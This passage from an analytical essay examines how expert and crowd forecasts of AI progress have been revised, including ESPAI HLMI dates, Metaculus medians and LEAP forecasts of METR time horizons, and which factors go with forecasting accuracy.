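Forecasters' predictions can also be compared with their earlier ones before the event happens. The year by which they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the survey of December 2024. According to Portfolio, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024.

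Forecast dates can move later even when there is no news. If an event has the same small chance of happening every year, the date by which it is 50% likely to have happened is always equally far away, so that date moves a year later each year the event doesn't happen. On that assumption, a forecast of 2061 made in 2016 would have become 2067 by 2022. If the forecasters had instead been nearly sure of a date close to 2061, six years without the event would not have changed their forecast. Real forecasts lie between these extremes, so a date that barely changed between 2016 and 2022 probably reflects slightly more optimism about the speed of progress. The one-year change itself is meaningless, because Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059 and revised it after improving the data cleaning.

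The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance moved from 2025 in the first survey to 2029 in the second, then back to 2027 in the third. By 2022, most of the time up to 2025 had passed without HLMI, so respondents had moved the 10 percent date later than in the first survey.

It is harder to tell whether the larger moves, of 13 and 5 years, show that researchers learned something or that they had been wrong before. There is a rule that helps. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities that the person expects to hold later. Someone who gives HLMI by 2045 a 40 percent chance might expect, with a probability of one third, news that raises this to 60 percent, and with a probability of two thirds, news that lowers it to 30 percent. The average is

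(1/3 × 60) + (2/3 × 30) = 40 percent

Good forecasters can therefore make big revisions, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of those revisions. If someone moves a date earlier every year and expects to do so again next year, they should move it now by as much as they expect to move it later.

Two large revisions in the same direction are not enough to establish such a habit, since two coin tosses match half the time. Several facts suggest that respondents learned from events. The largest revision came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Among people given the fixed-probabilities format, the change was far larger than chance would produce (p = 0.0001). The 2023 survey also went to researchers from four more venues, but those from the original two had similar opinions, so the new invitations don't explain the change.

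Other facts suggest that the earlier forecasts were wrong even given the information available at the time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 65 percent of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, so the acceleration had been noticed before 2023. The news also had oddly uneven effects on the answers. Between the previous survey and the 2023 one, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but anyone who had learned specific facts about what AI could do should have applied them to the narrower tasks first.

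Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had an earlier one. So no single correction, such as subtracting ten years from every date, would have turned the 2016 answers into the newer ones.

Forecasts can also change between surveys because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023, and each survey recruited its respondents separately. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, a full sample would have given a date earlier than 2042.

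*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models mostly drafted and RAND researchers reviewed, finds the same shift towards earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. It treats this agreement as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. But the people who use them all saw the same new AI systems and can read each other's forecasts, so their errors are probably correlated. The review also notes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration.

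On Metaculus, where forecasters can revise at any time, forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. Grace and colleagues report that its median forecast for general AI was 2039 as of 2023 and 2031 as of 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters. If these figures all belong to the same question, the forecast first moved eight years earlier and then more than a year later. The move to a later date may not reflect any news of slower AI progress, since the forecast date was about six years away in both 2025 and 2026.

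### LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon

Forecasts of measured quantities can be checked much sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a system can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A system with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

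In the eighth LEAP survey, which opened on April 20, 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year. A few panelists may have answered after the result came out, in which case the median forecasts before it would be slightly lower.

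The forecasts were low compared with the recent trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the 80 percent horizon has been doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the horizon would double twice by the end of the year, to 6 hours.

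On a related question, the experts forecast even slower progress, giving a 50 percent chance that some system would manage 8-hour tasks at 80 percent success by 2030. Starting from Mythos's result, the horizon would reach 8 hours in under ten months if it doubled every seven months, and in under six months if it doubled every 4.2 months. A date of 2030 makes sense only if progress soon slows sharply. The experts may have had reasons to expect that, and trends do end, but within three weeks a new model had achieved most of the progress they had forecast for the year.

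In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best system's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the question will resolve at 33 percent or higher. The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress on such tests.

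Both examples may be unrepresentative, like the two milestones that made the news. LEAP has asked many questions, and forecasts that are already wrong attract attention long before forecasts that are on course. Forecasts of record scores add to this bias because a record can only rise, so a forecast can be proved too low before the deadline but too high only at the deadline. The XPT results cover all of the tournament's questions that had resolved, so they are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress.

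### What went with accuracy

A short horizon has the clearest link with accuracy. Fye and colleagues found this link across many technologies, and it fits the results of the geopolitical tournaments, where ordinary forecasters were as accurate as superforecasters only when they forecast much closer to the outcome. The military forecasts, which scored 0.76, look like an exception, but lenient marking may explain their score. Nobody has shown how fast accuracy declines over horizons of several decades, because few crowds gave probabilities that long ago.

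Extending a steady trend helps with forecasting quantities. Quantitative methods were the best at timing in Fye and colleagues' data, and the crowd's median in the XPT was no more accurate than extending the current trend. LEAP's experts would probably also have done better by extending METR's trend. The evidence is fairly strong for quantities that somebody measures regularly. Extending a trend helps little with HLMI, because the forecaster still has to decide what level would correspond to machines that can do every task. Trends can also change speed, and a forecaster who relied on METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months would have underestimated the pace in 2026.

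The evidence that relevant base rates improve forecasts comes mainly from individuals. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, forecasters who referred to similar past cases were somewhat more accurate, but the questions were geopolitical and closed within months. When forecasting when a new technology will first arrive, people can also disagree about which past cases are similar. Someone who compares general AI with electricity gets a different date from someone who compares it with fusion power.

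Repeated feedback plausibly improves accuracy, but nobody has tested this on distant dates. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, the people who received regular accuracy scores produced the best crowd forecast, but they also had a different incentive from the others. A researcher who answers the ESPAI once and dates HLMI to 2045 gets no feedback.

Of the possible causes of accuracy, clear resolution has the least evidence behind it. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates. A clear question mainly helps people check how accurate a forecast was. The judges who struggled with Kahn and Wiener's list would have been surer of the 45 percent figure if the predictions had been worded more clearly.
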